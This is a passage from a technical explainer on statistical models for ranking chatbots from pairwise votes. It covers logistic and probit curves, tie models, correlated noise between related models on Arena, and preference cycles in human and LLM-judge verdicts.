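| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 5,500 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1,900 |

The logistic and normal curves are both almost straight near even odds, so they add up small gaps in nearly the same way. They differ more at extreme probabilities, where the normal curve approaches certainty faster. If five items are ranked so that each beats the next 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that the weakest will beat the strongest once in 82 comparisons, while probit predicts once in 287. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, note that statisticians usually prefer the logistic curve for paired comparisons, partly because its heavier tails fit real data better.

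Arena votes are mostly near the middle of the curve, because the site pairs models of similar strength. With their scales matched as closely as possible, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. An error of that size on a pair with a 72% win rate adds about 0.2 millinats per vote to the log loss, while the overdispersion in the 2024 Arena votes implies a total misfit of about 0.8 millinats. This agrees with the forecasting results of Tang and colleagues, where TrueSkill's normal curve scored within half a millinat of Elo's logistic one.

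The ends of the curve matter more in training, where a network can be very confident about a pair and wrong. The slope of the loss determines how much a vote corrects the model. Under Bradley–Terry that slope never exceeds 1, however far the chosen answer's score is below the other's, while under probit it keeps growing as the gap widens. With the scales matched, a vote to which the model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance produces about twice as large a correction under probit as under Bradley–Terry, so a mislabelled pair does more damage.

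Switching between the logistic and normal curves also changes the scale. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes both curves as $F(\beta\Delta)$ in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Here $\Delta$ is the trained model's own margin for the preferred answer, and $\beta$ sets how sharply that margin turns into a preference. At a margin of zero and equal $\beta$, the normal curve is about 1.6 times as steep as the logistic. A training run that switches curves but keeps the old $\beta$ therefore changes the effective scale as well as the curve's shape.

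### Comparisons of fitted curves

In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) compared the logistic and normal curves on a leaderboard for building interactive data dashboards. The eight entrants were seven language models and a set of human-made dashboards. A language-model judge compared the dashboards in pairs, giving 3,325 verdicts on 120 tasks. Both curves and a plain ranking by average win rate put the entrants in the same order.

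That agreement is weak evidence about the curve. Eight entrants make 28 pairs, which would give 3,360 verdicts on 120 tasks, so nearly every pair met equally often. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry always ranks items by their total wins, so it was almost certain to agree with the win-rate ranking. Other changes did affect the order. Two models with overlapping confidence intervals swapped places when Wang and Deng gave every topic equal weight, and two of the 28 pairwise orders reversed when they used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge on a sample of 560 pairs.

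A different approach is to learn the curve from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the scores fixed, sort the pairs by score gap, and find the rising curve that best fits their win rates. Wherever a larger gap goes with a lower win rate, the method merges the neighbouring pairs and uses their average.
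2. Hold that curve fixed and adjust the scores to fit it better.

Too many rounds cause overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data as a check. In simulations where the true curve was Cauchy, with much heavier tails than the logistic, the learned curve predicted unseen pairs better than plain Bradley–Terry when data were scarce, and also when there were many players or many matches per pair. Yamasaki attributes the gain with scarce data to overfitting by plain Bradley–Terry, which was unrelated to the shape of the curve. The gain with many players or matches came from replacing the logistic curve, which was wrong for these data.

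The real data came from sport:

| Data | Size | Gain in predicting pairs not used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Premier League football, 2024/25 | 20 teams, 380 matches | Only with a small share of pairs for training |
| Major League Baseball, 2025 | 30 teams, 2,430 games | Only with a small share of pairs for training |
| ATP tennis, 2025 | 457 players, 2,944 matches | Across a wider range of training shares |

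The simulations suggest that the football and baseball gains probably come from scarce data, so they are weak evidence about the curve. Yamasaki suggests that the tennis gain might reflect a wrong curve, but notes that this is hard to verify on real data. The learned curve also ordered players better in most cases, which Yamasaki attributes to its leaving hard-to-order pairs tied. Arena, which collects votes on language models, has far more comparisons per pair than these sports and fewer lopsided pairs, so I expect the scarce-data gain to vanish there and the gain from a better curve to be small.

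### Random votes and the lapse rate

Some votes carry no information about quality, because a visitor clicked without reading or hit the wrong button. Psychologists who fit similar curves to perception experiments call the share of such votes the lapse rate. If a share $\lambda$ of the votes are coin tosses and the rest follow Bradley–Terry, then

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

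The lapse rate squeezes the curve toward 50% and flattens its ends. With a lapse rate of 10%, even a perfect chatbot wins only 95% of its votes against a hopeless one, so the Elo lead calculated from an observed win rate can't exceed about 510 points. The most lopsided pair with plenty of votes therefore gives an upper limit on the lapse rate. If one chatbot wins 97% of its votes against another, the lapse rate can't be above 6%.

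Random votes also break the product rule. If voters choose A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, and the lapse rate is 10%, attentive voters must favour A over B 77.8% of the time. By the product rule, they favour A over C 92.5% of the time, and adding back the coin tosses gives 88.2%. That is 1.8 points below the plain Bradley–Terry prediction. Switching to probit causes a smaller shift in the opposite direction, so the two effects can cancel. A probit model with a lapse rate of about 6.5% predicts 90% for A over C, the same as Bradley–Terry with no lapses. A good logistic fit on one chain therefore doesn't show that the noise is logistic.

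A lapse rate also limits the log loss from an unexpected vote. If a model gives an answer a 99.9% chance of winning and that answer loses, the log loss for that vote is 6.9. With a lapse rate of 10%, the log loss for any vote is at most $\ln 20$, or 3.0, so a few careless votes can't dominate the fit.

### Three ways to handle a tie

Ties are much more common on Arena than lopsided pairs. Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) covers three later releases of arena battles, on text, search and images, in which roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws. The difference may partly depend on whether an analyst counts "both are bad" as a tie. The format of the comparison also affects how often people choose a tie. Wang and Deng's human annotators, who compared dashboards, chose "tie" in only 8 of 300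 judgments.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns ties zero probability. Chiang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, while Bakshi and colleagues drop ties. Under the half-win rule, a tie multiplies the likelihood by $\sqrt{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$, which is largest at even odds, so every tie pulls the two scores together. Dropping ties discards this evidence that the two models are close. Neither method can predict how often two models will tie.

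The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a threshold $\eta$. A voter names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than $\eta$, and otherwise calls a tie:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j-\eta)}}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-s_i-\eta)}},$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. A threshold of zero gives back Bradley–Terry. Glenn and David had proposed the same idea for the normal curve in 1960, according to the short history in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

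The Davidson model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third option with its own weight, proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' weights:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}{D}, \qquad D = e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}+\nu\, e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are. It cancels out of the ratio of wins to losses, which is $e^{s_i-s_j}$, so the product rule still holds for votes that aren't ties.

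Both models make ties rarer as the score gap grows, but at different speeds. If each model gives two equal chatbots a 20% tie rate, they predict:

| Wins per loss for the stronger chatbot | Ties under Rao–Kupper | Ties under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 9.3% | 13.0% |

When one item wins nine times for every loss, the two models differ by nearly four percentage points, which is several times the largest gap between the logistic and normal curves.

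The treatment of ties also changes the size of a lead. Suppose that in 100 votes A beats B 50 times, loses 30 times and ties 20 times:

| Treatment | Score gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Tie counts as half a win | 0.405 | 70 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.424 | 74 |
| Davidson | 0.511 | 89 |
| Drop the ties | 0.511 | 89 |

Counting ties as half-wins gives A a lead of 70 points, which corresponds to its average result of 60%. The same votes give a lead of 89 points when it is based on A's share of the votes that named a winner, 62.5%. Leads on two leaderboards that treat ties differently are therefore not comparable, even when the leaderboards agree on the order.

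The Davidson and half-win fits often rank the chatbots in the same order. In the Davidson likelihood, a win for chatbot $i$ adds $s_i$ to the exponent, and a tie between $i$ and $j$ adds half of $s_i$ and half of $s_j$. The Davidson fit therefore depends on each chatbot's wins plus half its ties, as the half-win fit does, and the two give the same ranking when every pair meets equally often. If each pair instead has its own tie parameter, that parameter absorbs all the pair's ties, and the scores equal those from a fit that drops ties.

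Those two extremes can produce different rankings. Suppose X and Y are each compared with the same opponent in 100 votes. X has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, and Y has 35 wins, 20 losses and 45 ties. If ties count as half wins, X leads with 60 points to 57.5. If ties are dropped, Y leads with 1.75 wins per loss to X's 1.67. Which one is better depends on whether a tie is evidence of equal quality or a refusal to judge, and we can't tell that from the votes alone.

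### The factored tie model

A single tie parameter assumes that any two pairs with the same score gap tie equally often. Ameli and colleagues found that this fails on Arena, where the standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models left errors above 10% on ties. A separate parameter for every pair would add thousands of numbers and risk overfitting, so they built something in between. Each pair's tie parameter becomes

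$$\eta_{ij} = g_i\cdot\phi_j + g_j\cdot\phi_i,$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ replaces $\eta$ in Rao–Kupper and $\ln\nu$ in Davidson. Each chatbot $i$ has a short list $g_i$ of numbers to estimate, and the lists $\phi_i$ are constants from a cosine formula that carry no information about the chatbots. The length of the lists, which is the number of factors, controls the flexibility. With 129 chatbots, ten factors add 1,290 parameters and twenty add 2,580. Ameli and colleagues chose a sum over a product because, in a product, one chatbot with a low value would suppress the tie parameter for all its pairs.

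They report that the factored model cut errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. That figure refers to each chatbot's overall tie rate, which the model is almost bound to match. In the Davidson version, maximum likelihood makes a weighted total of each chatbot's ties agree with the data for each factor, so the unweighted total comes out close too. For ties between individual pairs, the error measure fell only about sixfold, from 103.5 to 16.8.

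Both of those results come from the votes used for fitting. On held-out votes, the error on ties was 67.4 with a single tie parameter, 32.1 with ten factors and 66.4 with twenty. The halved error with ten factors suggests that some chatbots really do tie more often than their scores imply. With twenty factors the improvement almost disappeared, as it would if the model were overfitted. The advantage therefore depends on choosing the number of factors with held-out votes, and the headline figure is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts new ties.

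### Curve and ties compared on Arena

How a model treats ties affects its predicted probabilities more than whether it uses a logistic or a normal curve. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one moves a win probability by at most about one percentage point, which raises log loss by around 0.2 millinats per vote on a 72% pair and by much less on a closer one. If the 10% error on ties is relative, the predicted rate for a 20.4% tie rate is off by about two points, which raises log loss by about 1.3 millinats per vote. If the error is ten percentage points, the increase is far larger. A model without ties also assigns no probability to ties, which make up a fifth to two-fifths of the votes.

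The order of the chatbots barely depends on either choice. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from all 30 models they fitted, including some that let the noise of different chatbots be correlated. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ranged from 0.96 to 1. With 129 chatbots, a tau of 0.96 still leaves about 165 of the 8,256 pairs in opposite orders. A developer whose model is a few points ahead of a rival should therefore check whether the lead holds under a different treatment of ties before checking whether it holds under a different curve.

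## Closely related models and the limits of one score each

Even with a different curve or an added tie parameter, the model still assumes that the odds depend only on the gap between two chatbots' scores. Choice theorists have doubted this since 1960 for options that are nearly copies of each other. Chatbots come in families of near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or large and small models of one generation. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one is comparing two such near-copies.

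### Why near-copies should break the product rule

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. This axiom implies the product rule for choices between two options. The economist Gerard Debreu gave a counterexample with two recordings of the same piece of music. Suppose a listener has no preference between the recordings, and picks a different piece over either of them half the time. Luce's axiom then gives each of the three a one-third chance when all are on offer. But the second recording adds almost nothing new, so it should take its share from the first, and the other piece should keep about half. Later writers retold the example with a red bus and a blue bus.

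Near-copies can also make the model's predictions wrong when there are only two options. Suppose one recording has slightly better sound, so it beats the different piece 51% of the time, while the other recording beats it 50% of the time. By the product rule, the better recording should beat the other 51% of the time. But a listener comparing the two recordings has little to weigh except the sound, and might pick the better one 90% of the time.

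Thurstone's model can express this through correlated noise. Suppose every voter's impression of a chatbot has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors for chatbots $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho_{ij}$. Any error the two impressions share cancels when the voter compares them, so the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho_{ij})$ and

$$p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{ij})}}\right).$$

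A higher correlation shrinks the denominator and makes the same score gap more decisive. If unrelated chatbots have correlation $\rho_0$, then the gap between $i$ and $j$ counts for more by the factor

$$k_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_{ij}}}.$$

This factor is the decisiveness multiplier. If a score gap gives a 55% win rate when the errors are independent, a correlation of 0.5 makes the multiplier 1.41 and raises the win rate to 57%. A correlation of 0.99, as in Debreu's case, makes the multiplier 10 and raises the win rate to 90%. Bakshi and colleagues prove that if the three pairs among three chatbots don't all have the same correlation, one score per chatbot can fit them only by coincidence. They put the same multiplier into the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the log-odds $k_{ij}(s_i-s_j)$.

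### What pairwise votes can't reveal

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that the correlation for every pair cannot be estimated from pairwise votes alone, however many there are. For any set of three or more items with normally distributed noise, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations give exactly the same win rate in every pair. In the simplest case, all the items have equal scores, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

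The problem remains when the scores differ. Suppose A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 79% of the time. On the normal curve, each rate fixes the ratio of a score gap to the spread of the noise for that pair, giving ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Two quite different accounts produce these ratios:

| | Gap, A to B | Spread | Gap, B to C | Spread | Gap, A to C | Spread |
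|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are near-copies | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| B and C are near-copies | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Votes for the best of all three models can show which two are near-copies, but pairwise votes cannot, no matter how many are collected. A comes first 59% of the time if A and B are near-copies, because they compete for the same voters, and 65% of the time if B and C are.

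Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices always identify the scores and correlations, up to a shift and a change of scale that don't affect any choice. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Their bound on that number also grows with the inverse 24th power of the probability of the rarest ordering, so it gives little guidance on practical sample sizes when some orderings are rare.

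The experiments used maximum likelihood to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. In simulated data with equal scores and strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time and the one trained on pairs 50%. The gains on real data were small. On sushi rankings, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time, the pairs model 65%, and a model without correlations 66%. On film ratings, the best-of-three model did about as well as the one without correlations, though it did find that people who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like its sequel.

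Arena voters compare only two answers, so any estimate of correlations from their votes depends on added assumptions. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli and colleagues assume a simple structure in which each chatbot has its own noise variance $d_i$ and a list $\lambda_i$ of three numbers, and the variance of a difference is

$$s_{ij} = d_i + d_j + \lVert\lambda_i-\lambda_j\rVert^2.$$

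In this model, comparisons between chatbots with similar lists have less noise, so it can represent near-copies. It adds 516 numbers to the 129 scores. With ties dropped, the typical error in a pair's number of wins fell from 35.1 to 17.3 on the votes used for fitting. On a held-out tenth of the votes, it rose from 30.0 to 30.4, which suggests that much of the improvement was overfitting.

Ameli and colleagues also grouped the chatbots by their ratios of score gap to spread and found tiers that follow the leaderboard. The score gaps alone would tend to produce such tiers, so the grouping doesn't show that the estimated noise follows model families. To test that, an analyst has to specify which pairs are near-copies before looking at the votes.

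### An opposite prediction from limited attention

There is also a case for expecting votes between near-copies to be less decisive. Xing starts from the idea that voters have limited time and pay attention only as far as it seems worthwhile. The log-odds for a pair become

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality a careful reader would find, $\beta$ is an attention multiplier that falls as the difference gets harder to check, and $\eta$ is a default pull, such as a habit of choosing the first answer.

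Under this model, a vote can be near 50–50 because the answers are nearly equal or because a large difference, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer, is hard to notice. Bradley–Terry treats both as small differences. A difference of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 and a difference of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1 both give a 55% win rate, and Xing proves that the two cases can't be distinguished from votes alone.

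Bradley–Terry can rank items in the wrong order when voters' attention varies between pairs, even if most voters get every pair right. In Xing's example, A is better than B, which is better than C. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time because the flaws in C are easier to see next to B. With 100 votes on each pair, B has about 128 wins and A has about 120, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first.

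Xing's direct evidence for varying multipliers comes from a perceptual task rather than from preferences between texts. In it, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope linking the true difference to the log-odds varied sixfold between people. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds when there was no difference to 1.4 seconds when it was largest, so recording how long voters take might help separate close pairs from hard-to-judge ones.

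If near-copies are hard to tell apart, their attention multiplier should be low and votes between them should be closer to even than the scores imply. If the noise in judgments of them is correlated, the multiplier should instead be high and the votes more lopsided than the scores imply.

### Votes between related chatbots

Bakshi and colleagues tested this on the 2024 Arena log, with its 1.8 million votes. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair of chatbots from public names and documentation. "Version" pairs are one model at different dates or in different modes, "size" pairs are different sizes or tiers of one generation, and "same-lab" pairs come from different generations of one developer. All other pairs are unrelated and have a multiplier of 1 by definition. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, then estimated the scores and the three multipliers together:

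| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Size | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

The votes fit correlated noise better than the idea that near-copies are hard to compare, because the multiplier is larger for more closely related chatbots. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% win rate into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. If the errors for unrelated chatbots are independent, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The correlations would be higher if unrelated chatbots also share some noise.

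Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, two sizes of one Meta model, are a clear example. The larger model won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other chatbots imply 60.3%. In Elo points, its lead was about 105, compared with an implied lead of about 73. The sampling error on the observed rate is only about half a percentage point.

Xing's formula can still describe these results, because it has the same form as the one Bakshi and colleagues fitted, and $\beta$ can be high for near-copies. $\beta$ might be high if the similarity of two answers makes the remaining difference easy to spot. The data are evidence against the assumption that similar answers get less effective attention. Some voters may still fail to see a difference, since 44% of votes between versions were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots.

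The estimated multipliers depend on a fitted model, so Bakshi and colleagues also ran a check that needs no overall fit. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, they compared two numbers:

- The log-odds from the pair's direct votes.
- The log-odds implied by the pair's results against the shared opponents, with more weight on the opponents that give more precise estimates.

The two numbers come from separate votes, and under Bradley–Terry a line fitted through them has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for chatbots from the same lab. Smaller score gaps could explain some of the excess, since related chatbots tend to have them and the slope for unrelated pairs rises to 1.08 in the fifth with the smallest gaps. But when Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the unrelated pairs to match the gaps of related ones, their slope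 stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

The much smaller 2025 release gave multipliers of 1.23, 1.21 and 1.16 with the same 50-vote cutoff. All three are above 1, as before, but the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The newer data are consistent with the earlier multipliers and also with much smaller or larger ones.

### Checks on ties, prompts and timing

Many things other than similarity could make votes between related chatbots look decisive. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the 2024 analysis with different choices:

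| Analysis | Version | Size | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties kept, with a Davidson model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Prompt mix matched to unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
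| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Counting ties as half wins gives the lowest multiplier in every column, because related chatbots tie more often, so the half wins pull their scores together more. With the Davidson model, the version multiplier was 1.21 when the analysis counted every tie and 1.43 when it counted only plain ties.

Timing could have affected the multipliers because Arena shows new models often after launch, frequently against their predecessors, while the pool of voters and rivals changes. Fitting separate scores for each week barely changed the multipliers. Bakshi and colleagues also estimated a multiplier for 387 pairs of unrelated models that launched within 14 days of each other. It was 0.99, close to the value of 1 expected if timing has no effect.

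Differences between prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation. Two siblings may both be strong on code and weak on poetry, so pooling votes over prompts could break the product rule even if the votes on each prompt obeyed it. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each chatbot a score for each topic. The multipliers rose from 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. But the topics are broad, and a chatbot's strength can vary a lot within one.

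All the checks on the 2024 log reuse the same related pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of the 17 version pairs are from OpenAI, but the version multiplier stayed between 1.34 and 1.43 when any one model family was left out, so no single family produced the result.

### Similar wording

If near-copies are more decisive because their answers are alike, then how similar the answers are should predict the multiplier better than family labels do. Bakshi and colleagues measured similarity in wording by how many distinctive words two answers share, and similarity in meaning with a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. They also compared formatting, such as headings, lists and length.

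In the 2025 release, similarity in wording predicted decisiveness much better than family labels did, and adding the labels barely improved the fit. Each standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplied the log-odds by 1.12. Version pairs were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar than the average pair in one release or the other, which would multiply their log-odds by about 1.3 to 1.4.

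An earlier release of 106,134 votes, from June to August 2024, agreed only in part with the 2025 data. In the earlier release, formatting was the best single measure, and family labels added information to every text measure. Bakshi and colleagues cut the 2025 data to the same number of votes and still found that family labels added little information beyond wording, so sample size doesn't explain the disagreement. In both releases, similar meaning predicted decisiveness less well than similar wording.

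A common origin makes two chatbots write alike and might also make them succeed on the same prompts. The association between wording and decisiveness therefore doesn't show that changing a chatbot's phrasing would change how decisive its votes are.

### Corrections on unseen votes and new models

The multipliers are useful to a leaderboard only if they improve predictions for votes that played no part in estimating them. Bakshi and colleagues added six parameters to a Bradley–Terry model with ties. Each of the three relations got one multiplier for decisiveness and one for how often the two chatbots tie. These are the gains over the same model without them, in millinats per vote, on the 2024 log:

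| Held-out data | All votes | Votes between related chatbots | Who wins between related chatbots, from the decisiveness multipliers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of votes | 0.96 | 6.6 | 0.29 |
| A fifth of the pairs | 1.13 | 8.4 | 0.22 |
| Later votes | 0.58 | 11.2 | 0.14 |

Most of the gain came from predicting ties. The tie terms alone gave 0.91 of the 0.96 gain on a random fifth of all votes. The decisiveness multipliers helped predict the winner on random votes and unseen pairs, but their gain on later votes was too small to distinguish from zero.

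The decisiveness multipliers improved calibration. On the random votes, the actual log-odds between related chatbots were 9% larger than plain Bradley–Terry predicted, and 4% larger than the model with multipliers predicted. The leaderboard order barely changed, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots.

The six parameters also did better than Ameli and colleagues' covariance model. The covariance model did equally well on the 2024 log once it included them, so the family labels supplied most of the useful information.

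A harder test is whether the multipliers also work for models that didn't exist when the votes used to estimate them were cast. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the correction from the 2024 log and kept it fixed. They then scored the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated chatbots, and predicted the votes between related ones. The gain in predicting who wins was 0.14 millinats per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, so the test doesn't show whether the correction helps or hurts. They wrote the test code and chose the main outcome before running the test, but they had already analysed the 2025 votes.

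The frozen family multipliers seem to correct too much. Plain scores made the odds between related 2025 chatbots about 11% too close to even, and the family multipliers made them too lopsided. A frozen correction based on wording, length and formatting was better calibrated and reduced the typical error in a pair's win rate from 3.1 to 2.8 percentage points, but the interval for its gain in predicting winners also included zero.

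Direct votes between related models avoid this problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated votes on a new version of a chatbot and its predecessor, taking the 2024 multipliers as true. With 1,000 votes comparing the versions with unrelated chatbots, plain Bradley–Terry estimated the win rate between the two versions with a typical error of 3.0 points, and about 2.5 points of error remained however many votes they added. With 1,000 direct votes between the two versions, the error was 1.5 points and kept shrinking as they added more. About 260 direct votes were enough for an error of 3 points.

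### Three-answer menus

Debreu's original example needs a third option, so Arena votes can't test it. Bakshi and colleagues tested it with language-model judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts from Arena, and four judges (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each picked the best of two or three anonymous answers. They made 138,400 judgments in all, with the answers in varying orders.

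Each test compares two menus of three answers. Both menus contain an answer from one sibling and an answer from an outsider. The third answer comes from the other sibling in one menu and from an unrelated model in the other. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the outsider over the first sibling are the same in both menus. If the second sibling takes its votes mostly from the first, those odds are higher in the menu with both siblings. The unrelated model was about as strong as the second sibling, so that a difference in strength wouldn't shift the odds.

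Pooled over prompts, the log-odds of the outsider over the first sibling were 0.10 higher on the menu with both siblings (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), an increase of about 10% in the odds. The shift was positive for all four judges, ranging from 0.07 to 0.14, and for 51 of the 64 combinations of judge and menu design.

Pooling prompts can create such a shift even if every judge follows Luce's axiom on each prompt. Suppose that each sibling is four times as likely to win as the outsider on half the prompts, and the outsider is four times as likely to win as each sibling on the other half. The unrelated model is always as strong as the outsider. When the menu contains the outsider and both siblings, the outsider wins 39% of the pooled choices and the first sibling wins 31%. Replacing the second sibling with the unrelated model reverses these shares, which shifts the pooled log-odds between the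 outsider and the first sibling by 0.48.

Bakshi and colleagues therefore compared the two menus within each prompt. The average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still had clear shifts of 0.12 each, while the estimates for Gemini and Claude Haiku were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero. In the two-answer comparisons, closely related models also tended to win and lose on the same prompts. The correlation was 0.35 between versions of a model, 0.27 between sizes, and 0.09 between unrelated models.

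This suggests that much of the pooled shift comes from siblings having the same strengths and weaknesses across prompts. Some judges also seem to treat near-copies differently on a single prompt. Reward models score answers to one prompt at a time, so they wouldn't inherit an effect that comes only from pooling prompts. The limited tests on summarization data and MultiPref, a set of human preferences, haven't settled whether reward models inherit the shift.

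The judges' choices also don't consistently fit a nested logit, a model that groups similar options and makes choices within a group more decisive. Bakshi and colleagues fitted one to choices from two-answer menus. For three of the four judges, the estimated similarity predicted the three-answer choices worse than assuming no similarity.

Human ratings give partial support for correlated noise. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models of late 2023, with two to four answers on one screen. After removing each model's average, Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings correlated at 0.50 for two versions of one model, 0.27 for two sizes of one model, and 0.14 for unrelated models. The formula for $k_{ij}$ gives multipliers of 1.31 and 1.08 for the first two correlations. But the data included only two version pairs, and only one of them, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly showed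 the shift that Debreu's example predicts.

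## Preference cycles in human and model judgments

In a preference cycle, majorities prefer, for example, A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every ranking of the items contradicts at least one majority. This is a more serious problem for a ranking than votes between related chatbots, which are more lopsided than the scores predict but still mostly favor the better chatbot. Adding a decisiveness multiplier or changing the curve that converts scores to win probabilities can't remove the contradiction.

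Studies of language-model judges often report how many triples, or sets of three answers, received verdicts that form a cycle. A judge with a consistent underlying ranking can still produce cycles, so the rate means little unless we know what caused them.

### Three sources of cycles

Chance is the simplest source of preference cycles. A judge who ranks A above B and B above C, but votes with some random error, will sometimes pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

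Averaging can produce a cycle without any noise. Suppose three voters each have a consistent order:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Ramon Llull noticed this in the thirteenth century, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), and Condorcet later made it famous as the voting paradox. The same cycle can appear when one judge's preferences are pooled across different kinds of prompt. For example, a judge might rank three chatbots A > B > C on coding prompts, B > C > A on essays, and C > A > B on arithmetic.

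A single judge can also be inconsistent on a single prompt. Suppose a judge scores three answers on three criteria and picks whichever answer wins on more of them:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on accuracy and brevity, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. The judge would return the same cycle every time.

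The design of a study determines which of these sources it can rule out:

| Source | With many votes per pair | With one voter judging all three pairs on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Cycles disappear unless the items are equal | Cycles remain |
| Averaging | Cycles remain | Cycles disappear |
| One judge's inconsistency | Cycles remain | Cycles remain |

### How many cycles chance produces

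If three answers are equally good and each pair gets one vote, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so the chance rate is 25%. Cycles are less common when the answers differ in quality. In the earlier example with win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, where the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, 11.25% of triples are cycles, counting both directions.

The rate depends heavily on how far apart the answers are. These are the Bradley–Terry rates when A beats B as often as B beats C:

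| Win rate at each step | A beats C | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 22.2% |
| 75% | 90% | 11.25% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.0% |

With independent votes, 25% is also the ceiling for every model with one score per item, equal noise for every item and a rising curve. Let $x$ and $y$ be the win rates of A over B and B over C, both at least one half, and let $z$ be the win rate of A over C. The probability of a cycle is

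$$xy(1-z) + (1-x)(1-y)z.$$

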